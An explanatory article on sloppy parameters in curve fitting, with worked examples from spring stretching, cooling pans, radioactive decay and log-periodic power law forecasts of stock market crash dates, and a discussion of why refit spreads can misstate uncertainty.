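# Sloppy Parameters: Why a Fitted Number Can Jump Around and Its Measured Spread Still Misstate the Uncertainty

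## What a fitted parameter is and what makes one sloppy

A sloppy parameter is a number in a mathematical model that can change a great deal while the model still fits the data almost equally well. Sometimes that number is the one the researcher wants, as when someone fits a curve to share prices to predict the date of the next crash. A common way to judge how far to trust the fitted value is to alter the data slightly, fit again and see how much the value moves. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) objected to this practice in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*. They argued that the fitted crash date moves because it is sloppy, and that its movement does not show that the variance of those movements (a standard measure of scatter) is close to the real uncertainty.

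### Fitting a straight line

A model, in this sense, is an equation that turns inputs into a predicted output. Its parameters are the numbers in the equation that theory leaves open, so that somebody has to work them out from data. Suppose a student hangs weights from a spring and measures its length. The model is a straight line:

length = a + b × weight

Here a is the spring's length with no weight on it, and b, the slope, is how far it stretches per newton of weight. The readings will not lie exactly on any line, because the student reads the ruler a little high one time and a little low the next. Statisticians call these irregular errors noise.

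To choose a and b, the student tries a line, squares the gap between each reading and the line, and adds up the squares. This sum is the loss, and the best fit is the pair of values that makes it as small as possible. The gaps are squared because, if the noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the values that minimize the sum of squares also make the observed data most probable, as Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2010) explain in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares*.

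Say the student uses 21 weights, from 0 to 20 newtons in steps of one, and a reading is typically off by 1 millimetre. A repeat of the whole experiment would bring different noise and so a slightly different slope. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its average over many independent repeats. For the slope of a line it has an exact formula:

standard error = noise ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the weights from their average)

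The sum here is 770, so the standard error is 1/√770, or about 0.036 millimetres per newton. With four readings at each weight, the sum is four times as large and the standard error halves to 0.018. In general, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points. The estimates also centre on the true value if the line is the right model. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) use this standard result as the starting point for harder cases in *Think before you fit*.

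If the reading at 20 newtons lay 1 millimetre above the line, deleting it would lower the slope by 0.016, less than half a standard error. Deleting the reading at 10 newtons, in the exact middle, would not change the slope at all. Multiplying a point's gap from the line by its distance from the average weight and dividing by 770 gives an estimate of the shift in advance. The actual shift is a bit larger, by about a fifth for the end point, because including a point pulls the line toward it.

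### A long, narrow valley

The blogger poneill, in *Sloppy Models*, took a pan of toasted pecans out of the oven and recorded its temperature eight times over twenty minutes. The model was Newton's law of cooling, under which the pan starts at some temperature T₀ and approaches the temperature of its surroundings, S, at a rate k:

temperature after t minutes = S + (T₀ − S) × e^(−kt)

The best fit put the surroundings at about 29 °C and the rate at about 0.11 per minute, with a typical reading error of 1.3 degrees. These values are reasonable for a stovetop and a meat thermometer. But the temperature of the surroundings was uncertain by about 5 degrees, and the rate could have been half or twice as large.

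These two uncertainties go together. For twenty minutes, a pan that cools slowly towards cool surroundings follows nearly the same curve as a pan that cools quickly towards warmer ones. For a pan that starts at 60 °C, the formula gives these temperatures:

| Surroundings (°C) | Rate (per minute) | After 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min | After 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.11 | 46.9 | 39.3 | 32.4 | 29.0 |
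| 25 | 0.085 | 47.9 | 40.0 | 31.4 | 25.2 |
| 33 | 0.085 | 50.7 | 44.5 | 37.9 | 33.2 |

Lowering the surrounding temperature to 25 °C and the rate to 0.085 shifts the curve by at most about one degree during the first twenty minutes, less than the thermometer's error. Lowering the rate to 0.085 but raising the surrounding temperature to 33 °C shifts it by more than five degrees. If eight evenly spaced readings lay exactly on the curve for 29 °C, the second change would raise the loss over forty times as much as the first.

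The loss can be drawn as a landscape in which each location is a pair of parameter values and the height is the loss there. The best fit is the lowest point. The pan's landscape is a long, narrow valley. The ground rises steeply across the valley, which researchers call the stiff direction, and hardly rises along it, which they call the sloppy direction. They measure the steepness with the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Hessian. According to Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, such valleys are typically at least a thousand times as long as they are wide in models with ten or more parameters.

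A sloppy parameter jumps because of the landscape's shape. Slightly different data tilt the landscape slightly, which shifts the lowest point a little in a round bowl but can move it a long way along a nearly level valley floor. The distance grows with the square root of the flatness, so if the floor curves upward 10,000 times more gently than the walls, the same noise moves the best fit about 100 times as far along the valley as across it.

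Fitting a flat plane to data does not produce this shape. In *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) compared a plane with models of cell signalling and daily body rhythms, and only the plane was about equally sensitive to parameter changes in every direction. But polynomials are sloppy too, according to Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, even though their coefficients enter the equation as simply as the slope of a line does. Sloppiness arises when a change in one parameter can make up for a change in another.

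### Loose is different from impossible

Some parameters cannot be determined by any amount of data of the same kind. Preston and colleagues give the example of the curve y = A × e^(Bx + C). A and C affect the curve only through the product A × e^C, so for any given B, A = 2 with C = 0 gives the same predictions as A = 1 with C = ln 2 (about 0.693). Even perfect readings at every x could not distinguish these two pairs. In the landscape picture, such equivalent pairs lie along a valley floor that is perfectly level and never ends.

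A sloppy model can still have a single best fit. In *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) examined six models of biological systems, all sloppy by the usual standard, and found that perfect data would in principle determine the parameters of every one uniquely, at least among nearby values. They complained that biologists had been overlooking this, since many modellers took sloppiness to mean that they could not give their parameters unique values.

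In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology*, Gutenkunst and several of the same co-authors calculated that many parameters could remain very poorly determined even with 100 data points per parameter, each accurate to 10%. Because of the square-root rule, making a loose parameter 100 times more precise takes 10,000 times as much data. A different kind of data may take much less effort to collect. For example, someone who wants to know the temperature around the pan can come back in an hour instead of taking readings every minute, because by then the curves for 25 °C and 29 °C lie almost four degrees apart.

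### Three measures of error

Brée and colleagues' objection depends on distinguishing three quantities that are easy to confuse. The spread over independent data sets is how much estimates vary when somebody repeats the whole experiment with fresh noise, and the standard error describes it. The refit spread is how much estimates vary when somebody trims, shifts or resamples one data set and fits again. The distance from the truth is how far a given estimate lies from the true value. A forecaster wants to know the distance from the truth or, failing that, the standard error, but usually has only one run of history from which to get a refit spread.

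Efron and Gong (1983), in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*, compared the average admission-test score and average college grade of new students at 15 American law schools. The correlation between the two, which would be 1 if they rose together perfectly, was 0.776. The 15 schools were a random sample from a group of 82, and the correlation for all 82 is 0.761, according to *Resampling Methods*, a set of lecture notes from Montana State University. So the estimate happened to be only 0.015 too high.

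Leaving out one school at a time gives 15 refits, which run from 0.731 to 0.893 and have a standard deviation of 0.039. That is much too small to use as the uncertainty, because any two of the trimmed samples share 13 of their 14 schools, which keeps the refits close together. The correction in the lecture notes is to multiply the standard deviation by (n − 1)/√n, where n is the number of data points. For 15 schools the factor is about 3.6, which gives a standard error of 0.143. For 400 points it would be almost 20.

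The correction assumes that the points are independent draws, but share prices on successive days are not independent. It can also fail when a small change in the data produces a large change in the estimate, which tends to happen with sloppy parameters.

The bootstrap, which Efron invented, is another way of refitting. It builds many new data sets by picking points at random from the original, allowing repeats, until each is as large as the original. It then takes the scatter of the refitted estimates as the standard error. For the law schools, 1,000 such data sets gave 0.127. The method did decently for an ordinary statistic like a correlation when Efron and Gong tested it on artificial data with a known standard error of 0.218. The bootstrap figure averaged 0.206 over 200 trials, though a single trial was typically off by about 0.06.

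Bootstrap results centre on the original estimate rather than the true value, and drawing more bootstrap samples does not change that, as Hesterberg (2014) stresses in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*. If the 15 schools had happened to give a correlation of 0.9, the bootstrap results would have gathered around 0.9. Bootstrap results also tend to scatter too little when samples are small. Hesterberg recalls a British government survey of welfare cheating with only two people in each sampling group, for which the plain bootstrap would have given about 70% of the proper standard error.

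Coverage is how often the intervals from a given method contain the true value. A method for making 95% intervals has the right coverage if about 95 of every 100 independent data sets give an interval that contains the true value. Hesterberg finds that the most common bootstrap interval falls well short of its stated coverage in small samples. Checking coverage requires knowing the true value, so researchers generate artificial data from parameter values they choose, fit the data as if they did not know those values, and count how many intervals contain them.

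This gets harder when the parameter is sloppy. Suppose the noise in one run has pushed the best fit a long way along the valley floor. Trimming a few points leaves most of that noise in place, so the refits may cluster around the wrong value. Trimming more can scatter the refits widely, but then the scatter depends on how flat the valley is and how much data the analyst chose to cut. In either case, the scatter may not match what independent runs would show. Brée and colleagues thought the published intervals for crash dates, which came from shifting the start and end of a single price series, were probably too narrow.

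Formulas based on the steepness of the loss at the best fit can also mislead, because they treat the valley as a symmetrical bowl. Preston and colleagues give the example y = 1 + 1/θ. If a measurement gives y = 1.2 with a typical error of 0.1, the best fit is θ = 5, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.5. But if y is really 1.3, θ is 3.3; if y is 1.1, θ is 10; and if y is 1.0, only two typical errors below the measurement, θ is infinite. The range 5 ± 2.5 is a poor description of this uncertainty, which extends much further above 5 than below it.

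### Where the term comes from, and what sloppy models are good for

The physicist James Sethna and his group at Cornell University introduced the term in a series of papers beginning in 2003. They first encountered the problem in models of chemical reactions inside cells. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) lists later examples from other fields, including particle accelerator design and the study of insect flight.

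The group thought a sloppy model could still be useful. Its predictions can be accurate even when its parameters are loosely constrained, as long as the predictions depend on the same stiff parameter combinations that the data have already constrained. But according to *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026), scientists can then learn little from a good fit about the parameter values, or about whether the mechanism in the model is the real one.

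That doesn't help a forecaster whose answer is itself a sloppy parameter or depends on one. Both of the similar cooling curves give a temperature between 37 and 38 °C after twelve minutes, so either one is safe for forecasting that temperature. But they give different answers for when the pan will cool to 27 °C. With surroundings at 25 °C it takes about 34 minutes, and with surroundings at 29 °C it never happens.

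## Decay rates recovered from a sum of exponentials

Two radioactive substances sit in one container in front of a detector. The detector registers their total activity, but not which substance each emission came from. The problem is to work out both decay rates from the total. If each substance starts with an activity of 1, the total after t hours is

y = e^(−at) + e^(−bt)

Suppose the true rates are a = 1 and b = 1.2 per hour, or half-lives of about 42 and 35 minutes. The detector takes readings after 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 hours, and each reading is typically off by 0.01.

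With perfect readings the problem is easy. As Dufresne, Harrington and Raman showed in *The Geometry of Sloppiness* (2018), two of them are enough. Write p for e^(−a) and q for e^(−b). The reading at one hour is p + q and the reading at two hours is p² + q², so

(p − q)² = 2 × (second reading) − (first reading)²

For the true rates, the right-hand side is 0.00445. Its square root, 0.067, is the difference between p = 0.368 and q = 0.301, and the rates follow from p and q. But noise of 0.01 in the two readings gives the right-hand side a typical error of about 0.024, more than five times its true value. In roughly four repeats out of ten, the right-hand side is negative, so no pair of rates reproduces the two readings.

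### The Hessian and its eigenvalues

Fitting all four readings by least squares does better, and the Hessian gives an estimate of how much better. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss at the best fit. For two parameters it has one entry for a, one for b, and one for the pair, which appears twice. Researchers usually take it for half the loss, to get rid of a factor of two. Each entry is then a sum over the readings with two parts:

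H_ij = Σ (∂y/∂θ_i)(∂y/∂θ_j) + Σ (y − reading)(∂²y/∂θ_i∂θ_j)

Here θ_i and θ_j are any two parameters. The first part depends only on how strongly the curve responds to each parameter. The second part multiplies the gap between the curve and each reading by the curve's second derivatives. At a good fit the gaps are small, so most researchers drop the second part. The first part divided by the noise variance is the Fisher information. The noise variance is the same at every reading here, so the numbers below leave out that division.

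Raising either rate lowers the curve. The table gives the drop per unit rise in each rate, which is te^(−at) for a and te^(−bt) for b:

| Time (hours) | Drop per unit rise in a | Drop per unit rise in b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.274 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.181 |
| 3 | 0.149 | 0.082 |

The trouble arises because the two columns have nearly the same shape. If a goes up and b goes down by a suitable amount, the effects almost cancel at all four readings.

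The squares of the first column add up to 0.32288, the squares of the second to 0.20565, and the products of the two columns to 0.25537. These are the table's entries for a, for b and for the pair. The table has two perpendicular eigenvectors, and the loss rises along each by its eigenvalue times the square of the distance moved. The eigenvalues add up to 0.32288 + 0.20565 = 0.5285 and their product is 0.32288 × 0.20565 − 0.25537² = 0.00119, so they are 0.526 and 0.00225. Moving in the stiff direction raises both rates, b by 0.62 for every 0.78 in a. Moving in the sloppy direction lowers b by 0.78 for every 0.62 it raises a.

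The standard error along each direction follows from a simple rule:

standard error = noise ÷ √eigenvalue

The spring from the previous section follows the same rule. If the student measures each weight from the average, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 21 for the height of the line and 770 for its slope, and 1/√770 gives the slope error of 0.036 found there. For the two substances, the error is 0.01/√0.526 = 0.014 along the stiff direction and 0.01/√0.00225 = 0.21 along the sloppy one. The sloppy error affects both rates, giving errors of 0.13 in a and 0.165 in b, or about 13% and 14%.

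The errors along the stiff and sloppy directions also determine the error in a prediction. Gutenkunst and colleagues' general formula multiplies the curve's slope along each direction by the error in that direction, then takes the square root of the sum of the squares. At t = 1.5, between two readings, the slope is 0.416 along the stiff direction and 0.015 along the sloppy one. The contributions are 0.0057 and 0.0031, which combine to 0.0065. The curve's height there is 0.388, so the predicted activity has an error of 1.7%, while the percentage error in each rate is seven or eight times as large. At t = 6 the sloppy direction contributes 0.0012 and the stiff one 0.0002, but the curve has fallen to 0.0032, so the error is 38%.

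### Where the bowl fails

All of these errors are calculated as if the loss were a bowl with the same curvature everywhere. This is exactly true when the model is linear in its parameters, as a straight line or a plane is. For other models, as Dufresne and colleagues explain, the calculation becomes accurate only with enough repeated readings, and in practice there are often few.

The bowl becomes inaccurate a short distance from the true rates. Swapping the rates, so that a = 1.2 and b = 1, leaves the curve unchanged. The swapped pair is 0.28 from the true pair, which is only 1.3 standard errors along the sloppy direction, so a second, equally good best fit lies well inside the range that the standard error is supposed to describe. The bowl's floor is straight but the real valley curves, so the swapped pair lies slightly to one side of the floor. As a result, the bowl predicts that the loss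 there is higher by 7.1 times the square of the noise. The usual 95% region for two parameters ends at 6.0, so a region based on the bowl would exclude a pair of rates that fits exactly as well as the best one.

The table below compares other pairs of decay rates with the true curve, assuming the four readings lie exactly on it. The last column gives the rise in the loss in units of the noise squared, so a rise of about 1 corresponds to one standard error.

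| a | b | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 6 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.155 | 0.669 | 0.226 | 0.077 | 0.0032 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.155 | 0.669 | 0.226 | 0.077 | 0.0032 | 0 |
| 1.094 | 1.094 | 1.157 | 0.670 | 0.224 | 0.075 | 0.0028 | 0.1 |
| 0.92 | 1.31 | 1.151 | 0.668 | 0.232 | 0.083 | 0.0044 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.099 | 0.605 | 0.185 | 0.057 | 0.0018 | 93 |

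The pair 1.094 and 1.094 describes a container with two substances that decay at the same rate, and no one could tell it from the real container using these readings. Raising both rates by 0.1, as in the last row, makes the fit much worse.

The uncertainty in the prediction at t = 6 is asymmetric too. Moving along the valley floor to equal rates lowers the prediction by 13%, and going further repeats the same curves with the rates swapped. Moving the other way, to rates of 0.92 and 1.31, raises it by 36%. An error of ±38% therefore roughly matches the increase but greatly overstates the decrease.

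When a equals b, the two columns of the sensitivity table are identical and the smaller eigenvalue is exactly zero. The rule then gives an infinite standard error, although the readings certainly rule out rates of 0.1 and 10. The reason becomes clear in different coordinates. Let m be the average of the two rates and d half the gap between them. Then

y = e^(−mt) × (e^(dt) + e^(−dt)) ≈ 2e^(−mt) × (1 + d²t²/2)

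The curve depends on the gap d only through d², so it hardly changes with d near d = 0. The readings determine m to within about 0.02, but the standard error of d² is 0.03, three times its true value of 0.01.

Since d² cannot be negative, noise often pushes the fit to the limit d = 0. This happens in about 37% of repeats, and the analyst would then report two identical rates. In the other repeats, the standard error depends heavily on the fitted gap between the rates. The rule gives an error of about 0.6 for a gap of 0.1, 0.3 for a gap of 0.2, and 0.15 for a gap of 0.4. All of these are ordinary outcomes of the same experiment, and the analyst gets the smallest error in the runs where noise has pushed the rates furthest apart.

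Working with d² is much safer, because its standard error stays near 0.03 whatever the fitted value. If the fitted value is 0.01, two standard errors above it is 0.07, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.5, whereas the bowl would allow a gap of 0.8. The bowl would be a good description if the errors were small enough to put the two swapped solutions, say, ten standard errors apart, but that would take more than fifty readings at each of the four times.

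### Many rates at once

The problem gets worse in a regular way as the number of substances grows. In *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, Waterfall, Casey and colleagues (2006) considered a favorable case in which the detector records the activity continuously from beginning to end, the model is correct, and the amounts of the substances are equal and known. In the Hessian for the logarithms of the rates, the entry for two rates is then proportional to their product divided by the square of their sum.

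For two substances, the ratio of the large eigenvalue to the small one therefore depends only on the ratio of their decay rates. This eigenvalue ratio is 241 when one rate is 1.2 times the other, 17 when it is twice the other, and only 2 when it is ten times the other. So the trouble comes mainly from rates that are close together.

Waterfall and colleagues then considered twelve common radioactive substances with half-lives under 100 days. Each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, and the smallest was 10¹⁰ times smaller than the largest. By the square-root rule, the error along the sloppiest direction is 100,000 times the error along the stiffest. Taking readings more often would not help, because the record was already complete.

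The same pattern appears in a model of cell signalling with 48 parameters and in one from quantum physics. The eigenvalues are spread fairly evenly on a scale of powers of ten, with no obvious boundary between the stiff and sloppy directions. A fitted plane is again the exception, even with 48 parameters and 68 data points, as many as the signalling model, so having many parameters is not enough to make a model sloppy.

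Their explanation extends what happened with m and d. When the rates all lie in a narrow range, the total activity depends mainly on their average, then more weakly on the average of their squared distances from it, then on the average of the cubed distances, and so on. Each step adds another power of the small range, so each eigenvalue is smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor. The argument assumes that the parameters are interchangeable, and it depends on a statement about matrices that Waterfall and colleagues tested numerically but did not prove. Waterfall and colleagues suggested that real models, whose parameters are not all interchangeable, contain several groups of interchangeable parameters.

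Sometimes a change of coordinates removes the problem. The ordinary coefficients of a polynomial are sloppy because x⁵ and x⁶ look much alike on the range from 0 to 1, both flat at first and steep near the end. Waterfall and colleagues rewrote the polynomial as a sum of Legendre polynomials, which have clearly different shapes, and all the eigenvalues became equal. A good change of coordinates is harder to find in a nonlinear model, and the scientist may also need the original parameters. For example, someone identifying the substances in the container needs a and b, not just a good estimate of m.

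### The ribbon of possible predictions

Transtrum and colleagues plotted the two-exponential model's predictions instead of its parameters. If the detector takes three readings, each pair of rates gives three predicted values, which are the coordinates of a point in space. The points for all possible pairs form a surface. The actual readings are also a point, usually slightly off the surface because of noise, and the best fit is the point on the surface nearest the readings.

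Swapping the two rates gives the same point, so the surface is like a sheet of paper folded along the line a = b, and the fold is an edge. In the worked example, the true curve lies only a third of the noise level from this edge. When noise carries the readings past it, the nearest point on the surface is on the edge, which is why so many repeats give two equal rates. Another edge lies where one rate becomes infinite, meaning that the substance has gone before the first reading. Transtrum and colleagues found that in larger models the best fit usually lies on several edges at once unless the data are very accurate, so some parameters take extreme values.

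For models with many parameters, the surface has many dimensions, and each width is smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor. Transtrum and colleagues call this shape a hyper-ribbon, since a ribbon is long, not very wide and extremely thin. In their 2015 review, they traced the shape to the smoothness of the curves. A smooth curve that must pass through a few given points can vary little between them, and each further point lets it vary less. Models with loose parameters therefore predict well at points that lie among the data. In the worked example, t = 1.5 lies between two readings, while t = 6 is twice as late as the last one.

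### Do the eigenvalues depend on the units?

The 2015 review by Transtrum and colleagues states a serious objection to using eigenvalues in this way. Changing the unit of a single rate from hertz to kilohertz multiplies that rate's row and column in the Hessian by 1,000. The eigenvalues change even though the model's predictions stay the same. If the model has no exactly flat direction, replacing its parameters with suitable linear combinations of them can turn its Hessian into any other Hessian of the same size with no flat direction, including one with equal eigenvalues.

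One way to avoid dependence on units is to use the logarithms of the parameters, as Waterfall and colleagues did. A step in the logarithm is a percentage change, which is the same in any unit. Transtrum and colleagues add that the square roots of these eigenvalues are a good approximation to the ribbon's widths, which do not depend on the parameters.

Dufresne and colleagues define sloppiness more generally, as a mismatch between two measures of how far apart two sets of parameters are. One is how easily noisy data could distinguish them. The other is a reference distance that the researcher chooses. Taking the ratio of eigenvalues amounts to choosing the ordinary straight-line distance. On this view, sloppiness should depend on the reference distance, and the researcher has to state which one they chose.

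The effect of switching to logarithms varies from case to case. For rates of 1 and 1.2, the large eigenvalue is 234 times the small one, and logarithms reduce that only to about 223. Dufresne and colleagues also use rates of 4 and 1/8, with readings at times 1/3, 1 and 3. If the noise is again 0.01, the ratio is about 670, but with logarithms it falls to 1.9, and the readings determine each rate to within 3 or 4%. The ratio was large only because the same absolute error is a much larger fraction of 1/8 than of 4.

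The objection therefore undermines any ranking of models by their eigenvalue ratios, unless the parameters are on comparable scales. It does not affect the standard error of a particular parameter or prediction, because an error of 13% in a is 13% in any unit.

Dufresne and colleagues also proposed measuring sloppiness away from the bottom of the valley. They consider all the parameter values a given distance from the bottom and divide the largest change in the predictions by the smallest, rather than using the steepness at the bottom itself. In the worked example, the smallest change at a distance of 0.28 is zero because of the swapped pair, so the ratio is infinite. The Hessian at the true rates does not show this.

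### Sloppy is not the same as unidentifiable

Identifiability is an older idea than sloppiness and comes in two forms. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the noisy data confine it to a limited range. The two-exponential model is structurally identifiable only locally, because perfect data determine the two rates but not which of them is a.

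The six biological models in the previous section were sloppy but structurally identifiable, at least locally. *On the relationship between sloppiness and identifiability* (Chis, Villaverde and colleagues, 2016) later compared ways of choosing the next experiment. Experiments designed to make the parameters practically identifiable were more informative than experiments designed to reduce sloppiness. This makes sense because sloppiness is a ratio, and one can reduce it by making the stiff direction less certain, which has no benefit. A review, *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018), found sloppiness more closely related to practical than to structural identifiability, but equivalent to neither.

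Dufresne and colleagues constructed examples that separate the two ideas completely. For example, a model that predicts two numbers, a million times a and b itself, with the same noise in each, is extremely sloppy, but only because the data determine a so much more precisely than b. The data still limit both parameters to a finite range.

Their opposite example has two parameters, and small steps in any direction change its predictions equally, so the eigenvalues of its Hessian are equal almost everywhere. But very large parameter values all give predictions close to zero. If the readings are also close to zero, parameters of any size above some minimum fit them, so the range has no upper limit. The curve y = 1 + 1/θ in the previous section has the same problem. In both cases the Hessian at the best fit describes only the region near that fit.

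The threshold for calling a model sloppy is also loose. Chis and colleagues set it where the smallest eigenvalue is about a thousandth of the largest. In the worked example the ratio is 1/234, so the model is not sloppy by that standard, yet its standard errors were misleading about the rates.

*Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (Wang and Hao, 2026) proves that an estimate can still be stable when an eigenvalue of the Fisher information is zero, if the fit passes exactly through the data. The estimate's movement along the flat direction then grows with the square root of the change in the data, provided the model's output changes at second order along that direction. Two equal decay rates behave this way. Let d be the distance of each fitted rate from their average. With a noise level of 0.01, a typical error in d² is 0.03, which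 can push the fitted rates about 0.17 to either side of the average. Cutting the noise by a factor of 100 reduces this distance only by a factor of ten, to about 0.017.

If the fit does not pass exactly through the data, the part of the Hessian that the Fisher information leaves out is no longer zero and can add curvature along the flat direction. According to Wang and Hao, the estimate then moves in proportion to a small change in the data, and the square-root behaviour begins only when the change exceeds a size proportional to the misfit.

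They tested this on a model of a cell signalling pathway with seven unknown quantities. One direction was completely flat, because multiplying all the concentrations by some number and dividing the scale factors to match left the predictions unchanged. No amount of data of that kind could constrain it. Another direction was almost as flat in the Fisher information, with an eigenvalue of about one millionth, but the second derivatives did constrain it. The noise was large enough to put this direction in the square-root range.

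The term that the Fisher information omits from the full Hessian can have a large effect on parameter intervals. Wang and Hao fitted a model of HIV infection to the virus levels in two patients' blood. They computed intervals from the Fisher information and from the full Hessian, and compared both with intervals from a slower method that samples many parameter values consistent with the data. For patient 8, the Fisher intervals were only 1 to 8% wider than the sampled ones. For patient 3, they were 25 to 31 times as wide, while the full Hessian intervals were within about 2.5% of the sampled ones. Including the omitted term had raised the smallest eigenvalue for patient 3 by nearly a factor of a thousand and had hardly changed the four largest. The comparison does not show how often the intervals contain the true parameters, which are unknown for a patient, and Wang and Hao did not test this.

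## The date of a stock market crash: why the fitted date jumps

Since the mid-1990s the physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues have fitted share prices with a seven-parameter curve called the log-periodic power law. It describes a bubble as a price that grows faster than exponentially, with oscillations that quicken as the bubble nears its end. One of the parameters is the critical time, the date at which the slope of the curve becomes infinite, and its fitted value is the forecast date of the crash.

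### A curve that ends on a date

If t is the current day and t_c is the critical time, the formula is

price = A + B(t_c − t)^α × [1 + C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)]

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t_c | the critical time |
| A | the price the curve reaches at the critical time |
| B | how far the price lies below A; negative in a bubble |
| α | the exponent, between 0 and 1, which sets how sharply the curve bends upward |
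| C | the size of the oscillations |
| ω | how often the oscillations come |
| φ | the phase, which shifts the oscillations earlier or later |

Some researchers fit the formula to the price and others to its logarithm. The formula is undefined after the critical time because it would have to raise a negative number to a fractional power.

The oscillations follow the logarithm of the time remaining, so they speed up as the end approaches. When ω is 5.68, the time remaining at each peak is about a third of what it was at the previous one, so peaks might come 900, 300, 100 and 33 days before the end. According to *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* (Sornette and Johansen, 2001), Sornette first looked for this pattern in 1991, while working on the failure of pressure tanks for Ariane rockets.

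The economic theory behind the curve comes from *Crashes as Critical Points* (Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, 2000). In this theory, traders imitate their neighbours. As imitation strengthens, everyone is more likely to sell at once, so the price has to rise faster to compensate those who stay invested for the risk. The crash date is random, and the bubble may end without a crash. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (Brée and Joseph, 2010) tested the theory's implication that the fitted curve should never fall, since the risk of a crash cannot be negative. The curve fell at some point in 18 of 30 published fits.

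### What can make up for a change in the date

Brée and Joseph also fitted Hong Kong's Hang Seng stock index from 23 July 1984 to 1 October 1987, shortly before it crashed. The index rose from 747 to 3,950 in that time. Their best fit put the critical time 34 days after the last reading, with A = 5,779, B = −711 and α = 0.27. The fitted curve was typically 68 points from the index.

The table below uses this curve without its oscillations (C = 0) and doubles the time remaining from 34 days to 68. The third column changes only the date. The fourth also changes A to 9,408, B to −2,906 and α to 0.15.

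| Days before last reading | Critical time 34 days away | 68 days away, rest unchanged | 68 days away, rest adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,165 | 958 | 921 | 956 |
| 900 | 1,272 | 1,229 | 1,258 |
| 600 | 1,720 | 1,662 | 1,699 |
| 300 | 2,365 | 2,274 | 2,358 |
| 150 | 2,872 | 2,736 | 2,891 |
| 50 | 3,427 | 3,201 | 3,464 |
| 0 | 3,937 | 3,557 | 3,936 |

Changing only the fitted date lowers the curve by 380 points on the last day. When the other parameters are adjusted as well, the new curve stays within about 37 points of the original, roughly half the typical gap between the fitted curve and the real index. But one curve puts the end of the bubble in early November and the other in early December.

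Brée and colleagues measured this looseness with the Hessian for all seven parameters. They fitted the model to the 834 days before the 1987 crash, the number of weekdays in the window above. The model's loss landscape has many separate dips, and a search that only moves downhill ends in the dip where it starts. They therefore started from 20,000 different points and kept the best result.

In the fit to the logarithm of the price, the largest eigenvalue was 41,600 and the smallest 0.0000186, a ratio of more than two billion. In the fit to the price itself, the ratio was about 170 billion. The other eigenvalues were spread out between these extremes, as in the sums of exponentials. The sloppiest direction in the log-price fit was almost entirely the critical time, which made up 96% of the direction's squared length. The phase φ made up nearly all of the rest.

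In the fit to raw prices, the two sloppiest directions were instead mostly combinations of A and B, and the critical time dominated the third. Units explain part of the difference. Changing the critical time by one means a shift of one day in either fit, but changing A by one means a shift of one index point in the raw fit and a 2.7-fold change in price in the logarithmic fit. The critical time's rank is therefore weak evidence by itself, though it was among the loosest parameters in both fits.

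The same looseness appeared before other crashes. Brée and colleagues tracked the four eigenvalues of the nonlinear parameters over the 150 days before the Hang Seng crashes of 1987, 2000 and 2007, and found that they stayed widely separated. They saw no way to remove the looseness by changing coordinates, as one can with a polynomial, because that method needs interchangeable parameters. Leaving out the oscillations made the fitted date only slightly less precise. The trouble comes mainly from using only earlier data to locate the point where a curve becomes infinitely steep.

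### Dates that jump and diagnoses that flip

The separate dips in the landscape make things worse, because a small change in the data can make a different dip the deepest. Brée and Joseph listed several fits for some of the Hang Seng crashes:

| Crash | Fitted time remaining (days) | Typical gap (index points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 52 | 35.0 |
| 1980 | 26 | 35.6 |
| 1980 | 3 | 37.0 |
| 2000 | 290 | 711 |
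| 2000 | 264 | 720 |
| 2000 | 9 | 744 |

Across the fits for each crash, the typical gap varies by about 5%, while the date moves by weeks or months. The last fit for each crash has an exponent and a frequency within the ranges that Sornette's group considers normal for a bubble, but the best fit does not. An analyst who enforces those ranges would therefore announce a very different date from one who only minimizes the loss.

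The American market in 1987 gave a similar result. In *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, Feigenbaum (2001) fitted a nine-parameter version to the S&P 500 index from January 1980 to 30 September 1987. One dip in the loss gave a critical time of 14 November, and another gave 30 September, the last day of the data. The crash came on 19 October. The September fit had the lower loss, but its exponent was 1.06, which the theory does not allow.

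He also fitted the daily changes in the index instead of its level, then repeated the fit with more than a year of data removed from the end. The forecast moved to 19 June 1986, two weeks after the shortened data ended. Sornette and Johansen called this test naive because it discarded the data closest to the critical point, where the signal is strongest. That is a fair objection to his conclusion that the oscillations were absent, but someone forecasting in June 1986 would not have had the later data either.

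The verdict on whether there is a bubble at all can flip too. Analysts base it on the fitted parameters, and Brée and colleagues say that adding or deleting a single data point sometimes changes it. The case they cite is milder. Lin, Ren and Sornette (2009), in *A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals*, required the exponent to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. For the Shanghai index before its 2007 peak they got 0.905, which fails, but the exponent passed when they shifted the window by a few days. Any parameter near the boundary of a yes-or-no rule can flip this way, whether it is sloppy or not.

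### Reading refits as probabilities

Early papers on the log-periodic power law gave one date from one fit. Later papers fitted the curve many times to different stretches of the same prices and treated the resulting dates as a probability distribution.

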